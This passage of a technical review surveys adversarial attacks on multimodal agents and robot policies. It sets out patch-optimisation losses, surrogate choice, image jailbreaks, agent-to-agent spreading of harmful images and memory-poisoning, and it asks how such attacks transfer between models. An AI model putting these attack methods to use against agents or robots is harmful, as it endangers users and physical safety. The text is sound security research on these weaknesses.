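The failed attacks in *Agent Smith* help distinguish the encoder's role from the VLM's. When Gu and colleagues allowed only very small changes to the image, it sometimes kept spreading while fewer and fewer agents produced the harmful text. CLIP still selected the image, but the VLM no longer responded as the attacker intended. Agents that share a CLIP retriever but use different VLMs might therefore keep passing on an image that triggers harmful output in only some of them.

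*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) describes a later attack that exploits memory retrieval more directly, by altering a picture so that an agent's long-term memory treats it as a different one. The attack uses three CLIP models as surrogates because modern memory encoders are commonly trained in a similar way, so it relies on similar training rather than identical weights.

### Shared encoder or identical model?

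The table sorts the main results by what the victim had to share with the attacker's surrogate. The third column is an inference from the experiments and is least certain for closed models, whose encoders are unknown.

| Attacker's aim | Result | What the victim probably had to share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the description of a picture | Works on several closed models, but rarely with a precise match | Features similar to CLIP's | *One Attack to Fool Them All* |
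| Steer a web agent using CLIP encoders | 10–19% with GPT-4o | Features similar to CLIP's | Wu and colleagues |
| Steer a web agent through its captioner | 31% with GPT-4o, 67% with GPT-4V | The same captioner | Wu and colleagues |
| Make an agent choose the expensive product | 35–41% on three closed models | Unclear | Qian and Kang |
| Jailbreak with an image alone | 53.5% on five open models | Similar features, not the same weights | Yang and colleagues |
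| Jailbreak by making exact answers likely | Little or no transfer, even with the same encoder | Nearly the whole model, including the projector's early training | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Make an agent write an exact program | At least 92% on three attacked models, failure on a fourth | The whole model | Aichberger and colleagues |
| Get agents to pass on an image | Nearly all agents | The same CLIP retriever | Gu and colleagues |
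| Make those agents produce exact harmful text | Nearly all agents | A VLM the attacker optimised for | Gu and colleagues |

Only the retrieval result clearly depends on a shared frozen encoder, and there the encoder's output directly determines which picture is chosen. In a VLM, that output passes through a projector and a language model before the agent acts. None of these studies tests an image designed to trigger a particular action on agents known to have the same frozen encoder but different language models.

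## Can one patch make robots built by different teams fail?

In simulation, one patch made OpenVLA and UniVLA, two robot policies from separate teams, fail at most of their tasks. However, both policies are apparently built on the same VLM, Prismatic-7B. Patches made using OpenVLA did far less harm to π0, which is built on PaliGemma. There is little evidence from physical robots.

### How researchers test a patch

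Most of the studies use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows instructions such as putting a bowl on a plate. It has four suites of ten tasks. Spatial varies the scene's layout, Object varies the objects, and Goal varies what the robot should do. Long combines different objects and layouts in tasks with several steps. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task within a time limit. Some studies report failure rates, which are converted to success rates here unless otherwise noted.

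The tests run in a closed loop. The policy receives a camera image with the patch in it and produces a movement, the simulator carries it out, and the policy receives a new image, again with the patch. A policy can often recover from one bad movement, but small errors can add up over a long task.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for the later studies. The researchers pasted a patch into the camera image at a position chosen for each suite, so that it would not hide the objects or the robot. A pasted patch is easier for the attacker than a printed one, which the arm can cover and whose apparent shape changes with the viewing angle.

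In one study, a random-patch control lowered OpenVLA's average success rate from 76.5% to 71.7%. In tests by Xu and colleagues, random noise lowered the same model's success rate by 21 points. The position of the patch may explain much of the difference. Researchers who didn't run their own control therefore can't simply use the result from another paper.

The number of attempts also affects how precise the results are. Wang and colleagues ran 500 per suite, but some later studies ran 100. With 100 attempts, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and an average over four such suites has a margin of about 5 points.

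### An attack tied to one model's action format

OpenVLA represents each movement as seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It picks the numbers for position and rotation from 256 evenly spaced values, much as a language model picks a word. The strongest attack by Wang and colleagues finds the value furthest from the correct one and optimises the patch to pull the prediction towards it. If the allowed range is −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.3, the attack pulls the prediction towards −1.

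They made the patch on an OpenVLA variant fine-tuned for the Long suite. When they targeted the three position numbers, the task success rate fell to zero on that variant and on the variants for the other three suites. The attacker needs all the weights of the surrogate, the model used to make the patch, and the surrogate must choose its outputs from a fixed list of values. π0 could not be the surrogate because it produces movements by refining random noise instead of choosing from a list.

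### Disrupting the features instead

The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which Xu and colleagues introduced in October 2025, does not depend on the action format. It needs only the policy's vision encoder, the projector, and the vectors for the words in the instruction.

Let p_i be the vector for square i of the original image after the projector, p′_i the vector for the same square once the patch is present, and w_j the vector for word j of the instruction. With N squares and M words, the two losses are

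$$L_{\text{features}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_k)/\tau)}$$

$$L_{\text{words}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\big|$$

The constant τ sets how sharply the feature loss responds to differences in similarity. The attack maximizes a weighted sum of the two losses.

The feature loss measures how hard it is to match each square of the original image to the same square of the patched one. If each vector still resembles its counterpart far more than any other, the loss is close to zero. If each vector resembles all 256 equally, the loss is log 256, or about 5.5.

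The word loss measures how much the patch changes the match between the picture and the instruction. If the patch lowers the similarity between the square that shows a bowl and the word "bowl" from 0.3 to 0.1, that pair adds 0.2 to the sum.

The table gives average success rates over the four suites, in per cent.

| Victim | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7 | 53.3 | 0 |
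| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2 | 85.7 | 35.2 |
| π0 | 85.4 | 80.6 | 53.9 |

Xu and colleagues call the attack "model-agnostic" because the same method runs on different policies. They made new patches for each victim using its own encoder, so these results are not evidence that a patch made for one model works on another.

All the tests were simulated, and the set-up favoured the attacker. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in each camera's image. One printed patch on a table could not reproduce this, because the wrist camera's view changes as the arm moves.

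### From OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT

Lu and colleagues designed their attack, UPA-RFAS, for transfer, with an OpenVLA model as the surrogate.

The main part of the attack is a feature term J, which measures how far the patch δ shifts the surrogate's features. Lu and colleagues' proof about linearly related features, discussed earlier, is their reason for expecting such shifts to carry over. The attack also makes the surrogate harder to disturb during optimisation. It adds a tiny change σ to each image to weaken the patch's effect, and then improves the patch against these altered images:

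$$\max_{\delta}\;\min_{\|\sigma\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; J(x+\sigma,\,\delta)$$

This imitates an adversarially trained surrogate without having to train one. Two further terms affect how the language model processes the patch. One shifts attention from the important words of the instruction to the patch. The other makes the patch's features resemble words such as "open" and "left" and differ from the actual instruction.

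Lu and colleagues made one patch using the OpenVLA variant for LIBERO-Long and another using the general OpenVLA model and recordings of real robots. They label the results "simulated" and "physical", but they tested both patches in simulation.

The main model attacked was OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate policy fine-tuned from OpenVLA. For a version fine-tuned on all four suites together, the patch from the Long variant cut the average success rate from 98.25% to 5.75%, and the patch made from real recordings cut it to 40.25%. For four versions fine-tuned on one suite each, the two patches cut the average from 97% to 43.5% and 61.5%, respectively.

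These transfer tests had no random-patch control, but the older attacks in the same comparison provide a rough substitute. The weakest of them left the jointly fine-tuned version at 91.25%, so covering that part of the image probably lowers its score by no more than about 7 points. Most of the damage must therefore come from the pattern on the patch.

The results for Long suggest that shared training data matters as well as shared ancestry. Four of the six older patches cut the success rate of the OpenVLA-OFT version for Long to 3–4% when they were made using the OpenVLA variant for Long. When the same six methods used the general OpenVLA model and real recordings, success stayed between 80% and 90%, even though the general model is the direct parent of OpenVLA-OFT and the Long variant is only a sibling.

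Lu and colleagues also tested their attack with one part removed at a time, using the patch from real recordings on the separately fine-tuned versions. Without the feature term, average task success rose from 61.5% to 85.75%, so this term accounts for about two-thirds of the damage. Removing the image-hardening step, the attention term or the word term raised success by 0.75, 1 and 2 points respectively, all within the margin of error.

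Unexpectedly, the attack was weaker with some word lists than with no word term at all. The robot's success rate was 63.5% without the word term, but rose to 71.25% when the term used only action words and 75% when it used only direction words. A poorly chosen word list may weaken the attack, or results may vary a lot from one optimisation run to the next.

Larger patches made the robots fail more often. The robots' average success rate was 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image and 20.75% with one covering 10%. Larger patches also hide more of the scene, which may explain some of the drop, but the experiment did not test random patches of each size to check this.

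### Giving the policy a second arm

Wang's and Xu's teams both noticed that patches that disrupt OpenVLA often look like parts of a robot arm. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) found that one of Wang's attacks also produces strong robot-like features where the patch is, as if there were a "phantom robot" in the picture.

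Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned this effect into an attack in *VLA-Hijack*. They argue that a policy must locate its own arm before it can plan a movement. If the patch takes the arm's place in the features, the plan starts from the wrong position.

Their attack has a suppression term and an injection term. Let z_i and z′_i be the encoder's features for square i without and with the patch. The attack makes the suppression term as small as possible:

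$$L_{\text{suppress}} = \frac{\sum_i W_i\cos(z'_i,z_i)}{\sum_i W_i}$$

The weight W_i is larger where the encoder's attention is stronger, so the attack concentrates on changing the features there. The injection term makes the patch's features resemble those of an arm. It alternates between matching words such as "robot" and "claw" and matching the average features of the real arm.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't fully establish it. The weights follow the encoder's attention, which also covers the object the robot should pick up, so the suppression term may disrupt features in general. Without that term, the attack was hardly better than older attacks.

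A simpler test used an ordinary picture of a robot arm as the patch. It lowered OpenVLA's average success to 50%, compared with 68% for a patch of random noise. UniVLA succeeded 90% of the time with the arm picture and 93% with noise. CronusVLA, a policy that uses several frames at once, succeeded 90% of the time with the arm picture and 90.5% with noise. A patch's resemblance to an arm therefore matters for OpenVLA but has little effect by itself on the other two.

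The full attack transferred much better. Fu and colleagues made a patch using the OpenVLA variant for Spatial and reported an average failure rate of 61.6% on 11 other models. Three of those models were other OpenVLA variants, which failed almost every time. Without them, the average was 47.3%, compared with 8.2% for random noise. CronusVLA failed less often than average, still succeeding in 79% of attempts.

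Unlike UPA-RFAS, this attack was almost as effective when Fu and colleagues made the patch from recordings of real robots, with UniVLA's success rate still about 26%. Patches made on four UniVLA variants also worked on OpenVLA, cutting its average success rate to between 4% and 22%, but CronusVLA's average stayed between 81% and 86%.

### How closely related the victims were

The table covers patches used on models other than those they were made on. All figures are average success rates in simulation, in per cent. A dash means the transfer test had no random-patch control.

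| Patch made on → used on | Relationship | No patch | Random patch | Attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA for Long → three other OpenVLA variants | Same parent | 84.1 | 78.5 | 0 | Wang and colleagues |
| OpenVLA for Long → OpenVLA-OFT, joint | Same parent | 98.25 | – | 5.75 | Lu and colleagues |
| General OpenVLA → OpenVLA-OFT, joint | Parent and offspring | 98.25 | – | 40.25 | Lu and colleagues |
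| OpenVLA for Long → OpenVLA-OFT, separate | Same parent | 97 | – | 43.5 | Lu and colleagues |
| General OpenVLA → OpenVLA-OFT, separate | Parent and offspring | 97 | – | 61.5 | Lu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA for Long → π0 | Different ancestor VLMs | 92 | – | 86 | Lu and colleagues |
| General OpenVLA → π0 | Different ancestor VLMs | 92 | – | 83.5 | Lu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA for Spatial → three other OpenVLA variants | Same parent | 71.3 | 66.5 | 0.1 | Fu and colleagues |
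| OpenVLA for Spatial → UniVLA | Probably the same ancestor VLM | 95.0 | 93.2 | 26.5 | Fu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA for Spatial → CronusVLA | Unclear | 91.8 | 90.5 | 79.0 | Fu and colleagues |
| UniVLA for Object → OpenVLA | Probably the same ancestor VLM | 74.5 | 68.2 | 4.2 | Fu and colleagues |

The fall from 98.25% to 5.75% is weak evidence that one patch can make robots built by independent teams fail. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, and all three of its developers had also worked on OpenVLA. The result is closer to showing that an attack on one version of a product still works on the next version.

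OpenVLA and UniVLA make a better test because separate teams trained them and they produce actions in different ways. On Object, the patch from the Spatial variant made both policies fail at every attempt, so the joint failure rate was 100%. OpenVLA also failed at every attempt on Spatial and Goal, so the joint rates there equal UniVLA's own failure rates, 88% and 25%. On Long, the joint rate was between 80% and 81%. Without a patch, UniVLA failed at no more than 7% of attempts on any suite, so the joint rate could not have exceeded 7%.

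The π0 results show that a patch may transfer poorly even between policies whose encoders share a name. OpenVLA and π0 both contain a retrained SigLIP encoder, but Lu and colleagues' patches lowered π0's success by only 6 and 8.5 points. Those losses are probably real, since the margin of error for the difference is about 4.5 points, but most attempts still succeeded. However, *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger patch made on a dissimilar policy cut π0's success from 93% to about 25%, compared with 76% for a random patch.

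### Tests on physical robots

Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials with a UR10e arm on grasping, placing and manipulation tasks. Their attack succeeded in over 43% of the trials, compared with 100% in simulation. Lu and colleagues suggest that a real robot can partly compensate for bad decisions because its controller smooths the movement. Real scenes are also more cluttered and blurred.

In their own physical test, Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each, and the robot failed every time. If that means nine trials, the result is compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 72%. They name neither the robot nor the policy, so readers can't tell how closely the attacked policy was related to OpenVLA. They also report no trials with a random patch.

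One physical test did involve policies from different teams. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed a textured sphere with a 3 cm radius and placed it near a two-armed Aloha robot. Across five tasks, average success fell from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT, which another team built. They did not test a randomly textured sphere for comparison, so some of the loss may come from having an unfamiliar object in the scene. In their simulations, changing the lighting and materials and adding irrelevant objects more than halved π0's success rate before any attack.

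Yang and colleagues optimised the sphere's texture against both π0 and RDT, so it also doesn't show transfer to an unknown policy. Because their method needs only the policies' outputs, it could work whether or not the two share an encoder.

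## Is the shared encoder the cause of the transfer?

Shared ancestry seems to cause some, but not all, of the transfer between robot policies. A patch made on the VLM that OpenVLA and UniVLA were both built from harmed both policies much more than random noise did, and patches made on other VLMs harmed OpenVLA much less. However, a patch made on a policy with an unrelated visual encoder made OpenVLA-OFT and π0 fail in at least half of their attempts. None of these studies changes only the encoder's weights, so the encoder's own contribution is still uncertain.

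### Attacking a robot through its ancestor VLM

Pang and colleagues ran the closest test so far. Their attacker has the public VLM that the target policy was built from and some images with instructions, but no access to any robot policy. If the resulting patch harms the target policy more than noise does, the policy must have inherited a weakness from the VLM or otherwise share one with it.

The attack combines two objectives. The vision objective turns each visual token that comes out of the projector away from its original direction and makes it hard to match to the right square of the image. Inside the language model, the semantic objective weakens signs of the object, its attributes and its position. It finds these signs with a "logit lens", which compares the model's internal states with its vectors for words. If the states for some squares align with the word "bowl", the attack changes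 the patch to reduce that alignment.

Pang and colleagues made patches using Prismatic-7B and tested them on OpenVLA and UniVLA in the LIBERO simulator. Each patch covered 5% of the image at a random position. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with 500 attempts on each of the four suites.

| | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.75 | 93.08 |
| Plain grey patch | 48.15 | 74.35 |
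| Random-noise patch | 48.98 | 67.55 |
| Patch made on Prismatic-7B | 33.20 | 45.95 |
| Points lost to noise alone | 19.8 | 25.5 |
| Further points lost to the attack | 15.8 | 21.6 |

Noise alone accounts for slightly more than half of each drop. For both policies, the attack eliminates about 32% of the successes that remain under noise. But the split depends on the control, because UniVLA succeeds more often with a grey patch than with noise. Measured against the grey patch, the attack accounts for 28 points of UniVLA's 47-point drop.

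The attacker doesn't need images from the robot's own environment. Patches made with real photographs from BridgeData V2, a public robot dataset, lowered OpenVLA's success rate in the simulator to 32.9% and UniVLA's to 46.85%. Patches made with simulated images gave almost the same results.

Pang and colleagues suggest that the attack works best on tasks that require the robot to locate an object precisely. On OpenVLA, the patch lowered success by 27 points more than noise did on the Spatial suite, but by only 8 points more on Long. UniVLA doesn't fit this pattern, since its largest gap was on Long, at 31 points. A simpler explanation for OpenVLA is that noise alone cut its success on Long to 21.5%, so the patch could not lower it much further.

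These results concern the whole VLM more than the encoder. Pang and colleagues also adapted EDPA, the feature attack described earlier, so that it mainly disrupted the encoder's output before the projector. That version lowered OpenVLA's success rate to 46.2%, less than 3 points below its rate under noise, and UniVLA's to 59.1%. The vision objective, which acts after the projector, lowered the two rates to 35.5% and 48.05%. The attacks differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the policies' shared weakness lies in the encoder and projector together.

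### Patches made on the wrong ancestor

If inheritance matters, a patch made on a different VLM should do less harm. Pang and colleagues tested this by attacking OpenVLA with patches made on two other surrogates. The last two columns give OpenVLA's average success rate as a percentage.

| Surrogate | Encoder | Language model | Vision objective only | Both objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Llama 2 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
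| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | Based on Llama 2 | 44.58 | 43.78 |
| PaliGemma-3B | SigLIP, retrained | Gemma | 49.03 | 48.73 |
| None (random noise) | – | – | 48.98 | 48.98 |

The true ancestor was clearly the best surrogate. Pang and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the surrogate's architecture becomes less like the victim's, and that sharing a language model is not enough for strong transfer.

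Patches made on LLaVA probably do slightly more harm than noise, since 2,000 attempts give a margin of error of about 2 points. The vision objective doesn't run the language model, yet the patch made with it still did 4 points more harm than noise, so the effect must come through LLaVA's encoder and projector. The shared language model can explain it only indirectly, through the projector, which learned to produce tokens for a Llama-type model.

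A shared encoder name didn't help the attacker with PaliGemma either. PaliGemma and OpenVLA both contain retrained SigLIP encoders of the same size, but the PaliGemma patch did no more harm than noise, and a patch made on a CLIP-based model did slightly more. Separate retraining may have made the two SigLIP encoders too different for the patch to transfer. OpenVLA also has DINOv2, which may have supplied good features even if the patch corrupted SigLIP's. Or the PaliGemma patch may have been weak, as Pang and colleagues don't report how much it disrupts PaliGemma itself.

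The three surrogates also differ from one another in projector, language model and training data. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the right ancestor helps an attacker, but it can't show how much of that help comes from the encoder.

### Why did π0.5 resist?

π0.5 descends from PaliGemma, so a PaliGemma patch should work on it if ancestry is enough. It didn't. The policy succeeded in 96.6% of attempts without a patch, 94.6% with noise and 93.6% with the attack. An older attack on robot actions, made on OpenVLA, lowered π0.5's success to 87.7%, or 82.9% when the attacker used real photographs. An unrelated policy was thus a better surrogate than the true ancestor, though a different attack method may account for this.

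Pang and colleagues offer two explanations. Training may have changed PaliGemma's weights so much that the old weakness disappeared, or π0.5's action expert may smooth out the disturbance as it refines a movement over many steps. They did not test either explanation separately. Comparing patches made on PaliGemma with patches made on π0.5's own retrained encoder could test the first, and replacing the action expert while keeping that encoder could test the second.

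Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, provide part of the answer by attacking π0 and π0.5 with full access to their weights. Each of the policies' ten refinement steps adds a small correction to the planned movement A, which starts as random noise:

$$A^{\tau+\Delta\tau} = A^{\tau} + \Delta\tau\; v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here o stands for the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, and v is the correction the policy computes from them. The variable τ runs from 0 to 1 in steps of Δτ = 0.1. The DRIFT patch covers part of the gripper in the wrist camera's view and makes the first correction as different as possible from the normal one.

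In simulation, the patch made π0 fail at 99.8% of the attempts it would otherwise have completed, and π0.5 at 99.3%, though π0.5 needed a larger patch, about 8% of the wrist image instead of 2%. Random patches of the same sizes caused only 3.7% and 6.5% of those attempts to fail. In the five attempts on π0 that Tae and Lee examined closely, the robot closed its gripper almost at once and never reached the object.

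Repeated refinement is therefore not a general protection. Tae and Lee also showed π0 the patch during one early correction and clean images during all the others. The resulting error shrank at first, then grew about threefold.

Refinement might still smooth out the disturbance from an encoder attack. When Tae and Lee tried EDPA, it removed 25.3% of π0's successes but only 1.5% of π0.5's, less than noise did. They apparently computed the attack on each policy's own backbone. If so, the attacker already had the changed PaliGemma weights, so those changes can't explain why EDPA failed on π0.5. Smoothing can't be the whole explanation either, because π0 generates its movements in the same way. The 25.3% is somewhat uncertain because the random patch for π0 covered only a quarter of the EDPA patch's area.

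DRIFT patches also transferred poorly between π0 and π0.5, which both descend from PaliGemma. A patch made on π0 removed 8.9% of π0.5's successes, compared with 6.5% for noise. A patch made on π0.5 removed 24.7% of π0's successes, but there was no noise control of the same size. Common ancestry therefore doesn't guarantee transfer. But because DRIFT attacks the corrections, its patches may exploit weights in the action experts rather than the inherited visual features.

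### A patch from an unrelated policy

Liu and colleagues made their patch using Fast-WAM, a world-action model, which is a type of video-based robot policy. Their method, the Object-Associated Patch Attack, changes the internal states that Fast-WAM's action expert uses to produce movements. The simulator places the 25 cm-wide square patch on the surface beneath the object that the robot should move, so both cameras show the same patch in correct perspective and objects can hide parts of it.

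Fast-WAM has no CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2 encoder. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (*Fast-WAM*, 2026) built it on Wan2.2-5B, a video generator. Wan's autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, turns the camera images into a compact form that the rest of the model processes.

Of the four victims, π0 has PaliGemma's SigLIP encoder, as noted earlier. The encoders of the other three are also on record:

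- OpenVLA-OFT uses SigLIP and DINOv2, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).
- LaWAM combines the VLM Qwen3-VL with a frozen DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2 (Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaWAM*, give the details).
- Cosmos Policy uses the autoencoder of Wan2.1, an earlier version of Fast-WAM's, according to *Cosmos Policy* (2026).

Liu and colleagues made two versions of the patch using different measures of the change in internal states, and the results were similar. The table shows the version based on cosine distance. Success rates are percentages, each based on 400 attempts. The last column shows how much the attack reduced the success rate, as a share of the rate under noise.

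| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Attack | Further successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM (surrogate) | 95.5 | 62.25 | 32.5 | 48% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.75 | 55% |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.25 | 36.75 | 60% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.5 | 50.0 | 43% |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.25 | 26.0 | 66% |

None of the victims has Fast-WAM's encoder, so shared encoder weights can't explain these results. Harm also didn't increase with similarity between encoders. Cosmos Policy's encoder is the most closely related to Fast-WAM's, but LaWAM and π0 lost a larger share of their successes. The attack removed a smaller share of successes from Fast-WAM than from three of the four victims, partly because noise had already harmed Fast-WAM so much.

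By the same measure, the ancestor attack removed 32% from OpenVLA and UniVLA. The comparison shows that strong transfer is possible without a shared encoder, but not that an unrelated policy is a better surrogate, since the patches differ in size, position and method.

### How much does the patch's position matter?

Liu and colleagues also moved the patch to three fixed places on the table, chosen without regard to the object. OpenVLA-OFT then succeeded in 78% to 87% of attempts, compared with 50% when the patch was beneath the object. π0 succeeded in 50.5% to 82.5%, compared with 26%.

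Position alone doesn't explain the harm either. With random noise beneath the object, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 87.5% of attempts. At least for this policy, the attack needs both the optimised pattern and the right position. For π0, the patch did considerable harm in the centre of the table, but without a random patch in the same position, we can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of the position.

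Another test suggests the damage is local. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch beneath the second object. Almost every attempt failed, but in about 90% of the failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. A patch that corrupted the features of the whole scene should have spoiled the first movement as well. The patch may do most of its harm when the gripper approaches and the patch fills much of the wrist camera's view. Or its pattern may make the object above it hard to distinguish from the background. Either effect could occur in policies with quite different encoders.

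Patches made with DRIFT's basic objective transferred better to π0 from an unrelated policy than from a close relative, and their position and size may also explain this. Tae and Lee made the original patch, which was small and fixed to the gripper, on π0.5, the close relative. It removed about a quarter of π0's successes. Liu and colleagues adapted DRIFT to Fast-WAM, the unrelated policy, and placed a larger patch beneath the object. This lowered π0's success from 93% to 34.75%, compared with 76.25% for noise.

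Shared training data is another possible cause. All five policies in Liu's tests had apparently learned from LIBERO demonstrations, and the attacker used LIBERO-Long demonstrations to make the patch. On OpenVLA-OFT, the patch reduced success on Long to 10%, compared with 71% under noise, but on Spatial only to 80%, compared with 88% under noise. But it also greatly reduced success on Object, which the attacker had not used. The policies may have learned similar habits from similar demonstrations, such as relying on the appearance of the table around an object.

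### Do separately trained networks learn the same weaknesses?

Networks may also become vulnerable to the same images because they learn similar features, even if they share no weights. An influential version of this idea comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and treat a feature f as a number computed from an image x. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the right class:

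$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a faint texture appears more often in photographs of dogs than of cats, and its average agreement with the class is 0.4. If tiny changes to the pixels can lower this to −0.2, the texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn to rely on the texture. Another network trained on similar photographs will probably learn to rely on it too, and a change that reverses the texture will then fool both.

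Ilyas and colleagues supported this idea by training a new network on altered images. They changed each image slightly so that an already trained classifier put it in a wrong class, then gave the image that wrong label. The labels looked like mistakes to people, but the new network did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The slight changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes that a network with different weights could use.

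Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial images can also have other causes. Their experiment used image classifiers, which learn to sort similar pictures into the same classes, whereas robot encoders learn from different data with different objectives.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that networks become more alike as they grow, even when one processes images and another text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. One sign of this is that as vision and language models get larger, they become more similar in which items they represent as close together. If so, attacks might transfer more easily between future encoders, regardless of who trains them.

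Later work narrows this claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether the usual similarity scores show real convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to convergence. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the pairs of items and measuring how much similarity appears by chance. After that correction, most measures of overall similarity no longer rise with model size. Models do increasingly agree on an item's nearest neighbours, but not on the distances to them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds that the kind of agreement between separately trained models depends on how they were trained and for what objective. That matters here because CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 have different objectives.

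If two encoders agree about which ordinary images are similar, that is weak evidence that attacks will transfer between them, because an attacker deliberately makes an unusual image. For example, both encoders may place a photograph of a mug near photographs of cups, but a printed pattern that moves the mug far from the cups in one encoder may hardly move it in the other.

### Tests of convergence with actual attacks

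Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights. Image changes made to fool one classifier worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Strong transfer therefore doesn't require shared weights, at least when the networks are otherwise this similar.

Their experiments with language models show that attacks can also transfer because the models are closely related. They fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved it at several stages, which gave 13 versions. They then attacked the models' internal inputs directly. These attacks transferred consistently between the 13 versions but mostly failed between separately developed models. The internal states of any two versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for separately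 developed models.

The same experiments show that a single similarity score can mislead. Some pairs of separately developed models scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, a common measure of overall similarity that is unaffected by rotations, but attacks still rarely transferred between them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) instead proposes predicting transfer between language models from the nearest neighbours they share. A useful score for encoders would have to compare how they respond to attacks as well as to ordinary images.

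*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) makes that kind of comparison for image classifiers by measuring whether two classifiers are sensitive to attacks in the same parts of an image. The overlap was close to zero between ordinary classifiers but consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed. Attack transfer followed the same pattern. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise reports that adversarially trained classifiers make better surrogates, as FARE and TeCoA did in the attacks on VLMs.

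This evidence partly conflicts with the idea that ordinary networks share fragile features. It suggests that networks are more likely to share features that are hard to disturb. A visible patch can disturb even those features, because its pixels can take any colour. That would help explain why large patches transfer between robots with unrelated encoders, while small changes to an image often fail to transfer between VLMs. None of these convergence studies tests robots, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

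### An experiment that varies only the encoder's weights

A direct test would start with two encoders, A and B, that have the same architecture, training images and objective but different random starting weights. Researchers would build robot policies on each encoder and keep the encoders frozen. They would use the same design, language model and demonstrations for every policy, but train each policy's projector and action expert separately from scratch.

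They would then make patches using each encoder alone and try them on both kinds of policy. Let h_AB be the harm that a patch made on A does to a policy containing B:

$$h_{AB} = \frac{s_{\text{noise}} - s_{\text{patch}}}{s_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here s_noise and s_patch are the policy's success rates with a random patch and with the attack, in the same position. The effect of sharing weights is

$$\frac{h_{AA}+h_{BB}}{2} \;-\; \frac{h_{AB}+h_{BA}}{2}$$

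Suppose patches made on two encoders remove 60% and 50% of successes when policies use the same encoder as the patch, but 45% and 35% when they use the other one. The averages are 55% and 40%, so sharing weights adds 15 points. The other 40 points come from something else, such as the encoders' shared training images or the robots' shared demonstrations. If the patches did no harm to policies with the other encoder, the shared weights would be the cause. Testing patches from both encoders keeps one strong patch or one fragile policy from determining the result.

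Pang and colleagues report results for three of the four patch and model combinations in a rough version of this design. The Prismatic patch removed 32% of OpenVLA's successes under noise, while the PaliGemma patch removed about 1% from both OpenVLA and π0.5. The missing combination is the Prismatic patch on π0.5. If that patch also failed, π0.5 might be hard to attack in this way, and the PaliGemma patch's failure on it would reveal little about inheritance.

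Three additions would separate the remaining explanations:

- Fine-tune encoder A by increasing amounts and test the same patch at each stage, to find out how much retraining removes the inherited weakness.
- Add an encoder with a different objective and different training images, to test whether separately developed encoders converge on the same weaknesses.
- Train some policies on demonstrations from another set of tasks and scenes, to measure the effect of shared robot data.

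Each test should include patches both beneath the object and elsewhere on the table, with a noise control in every position.

Training two encoders the size of CLIP would take a lot of compute, but small ones would be enough for a first test. The fine-tuning part of the experiment could use a full-sized robot policy, because adapting one takes much less compute. *OpenVLA* reports that LoRA fine-tuning for a new task takes 10 to 15 hours on a single A100 GPU.

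The researchers would need to test several pairs of encoders, with several patches for each encoder. In Tae and Lee's tests, an older attack removed an average of 33% of π0.5's successes on the Object suite, but the standard deviation over three runs was 47 points. The attack must have worked almost completely in one run and hardly at all in the others. With only one patch per encoder, chance variation this large could easily be mistaken for an effect of shared weights.

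## What happens if the shared encoder itself has been tampered with?

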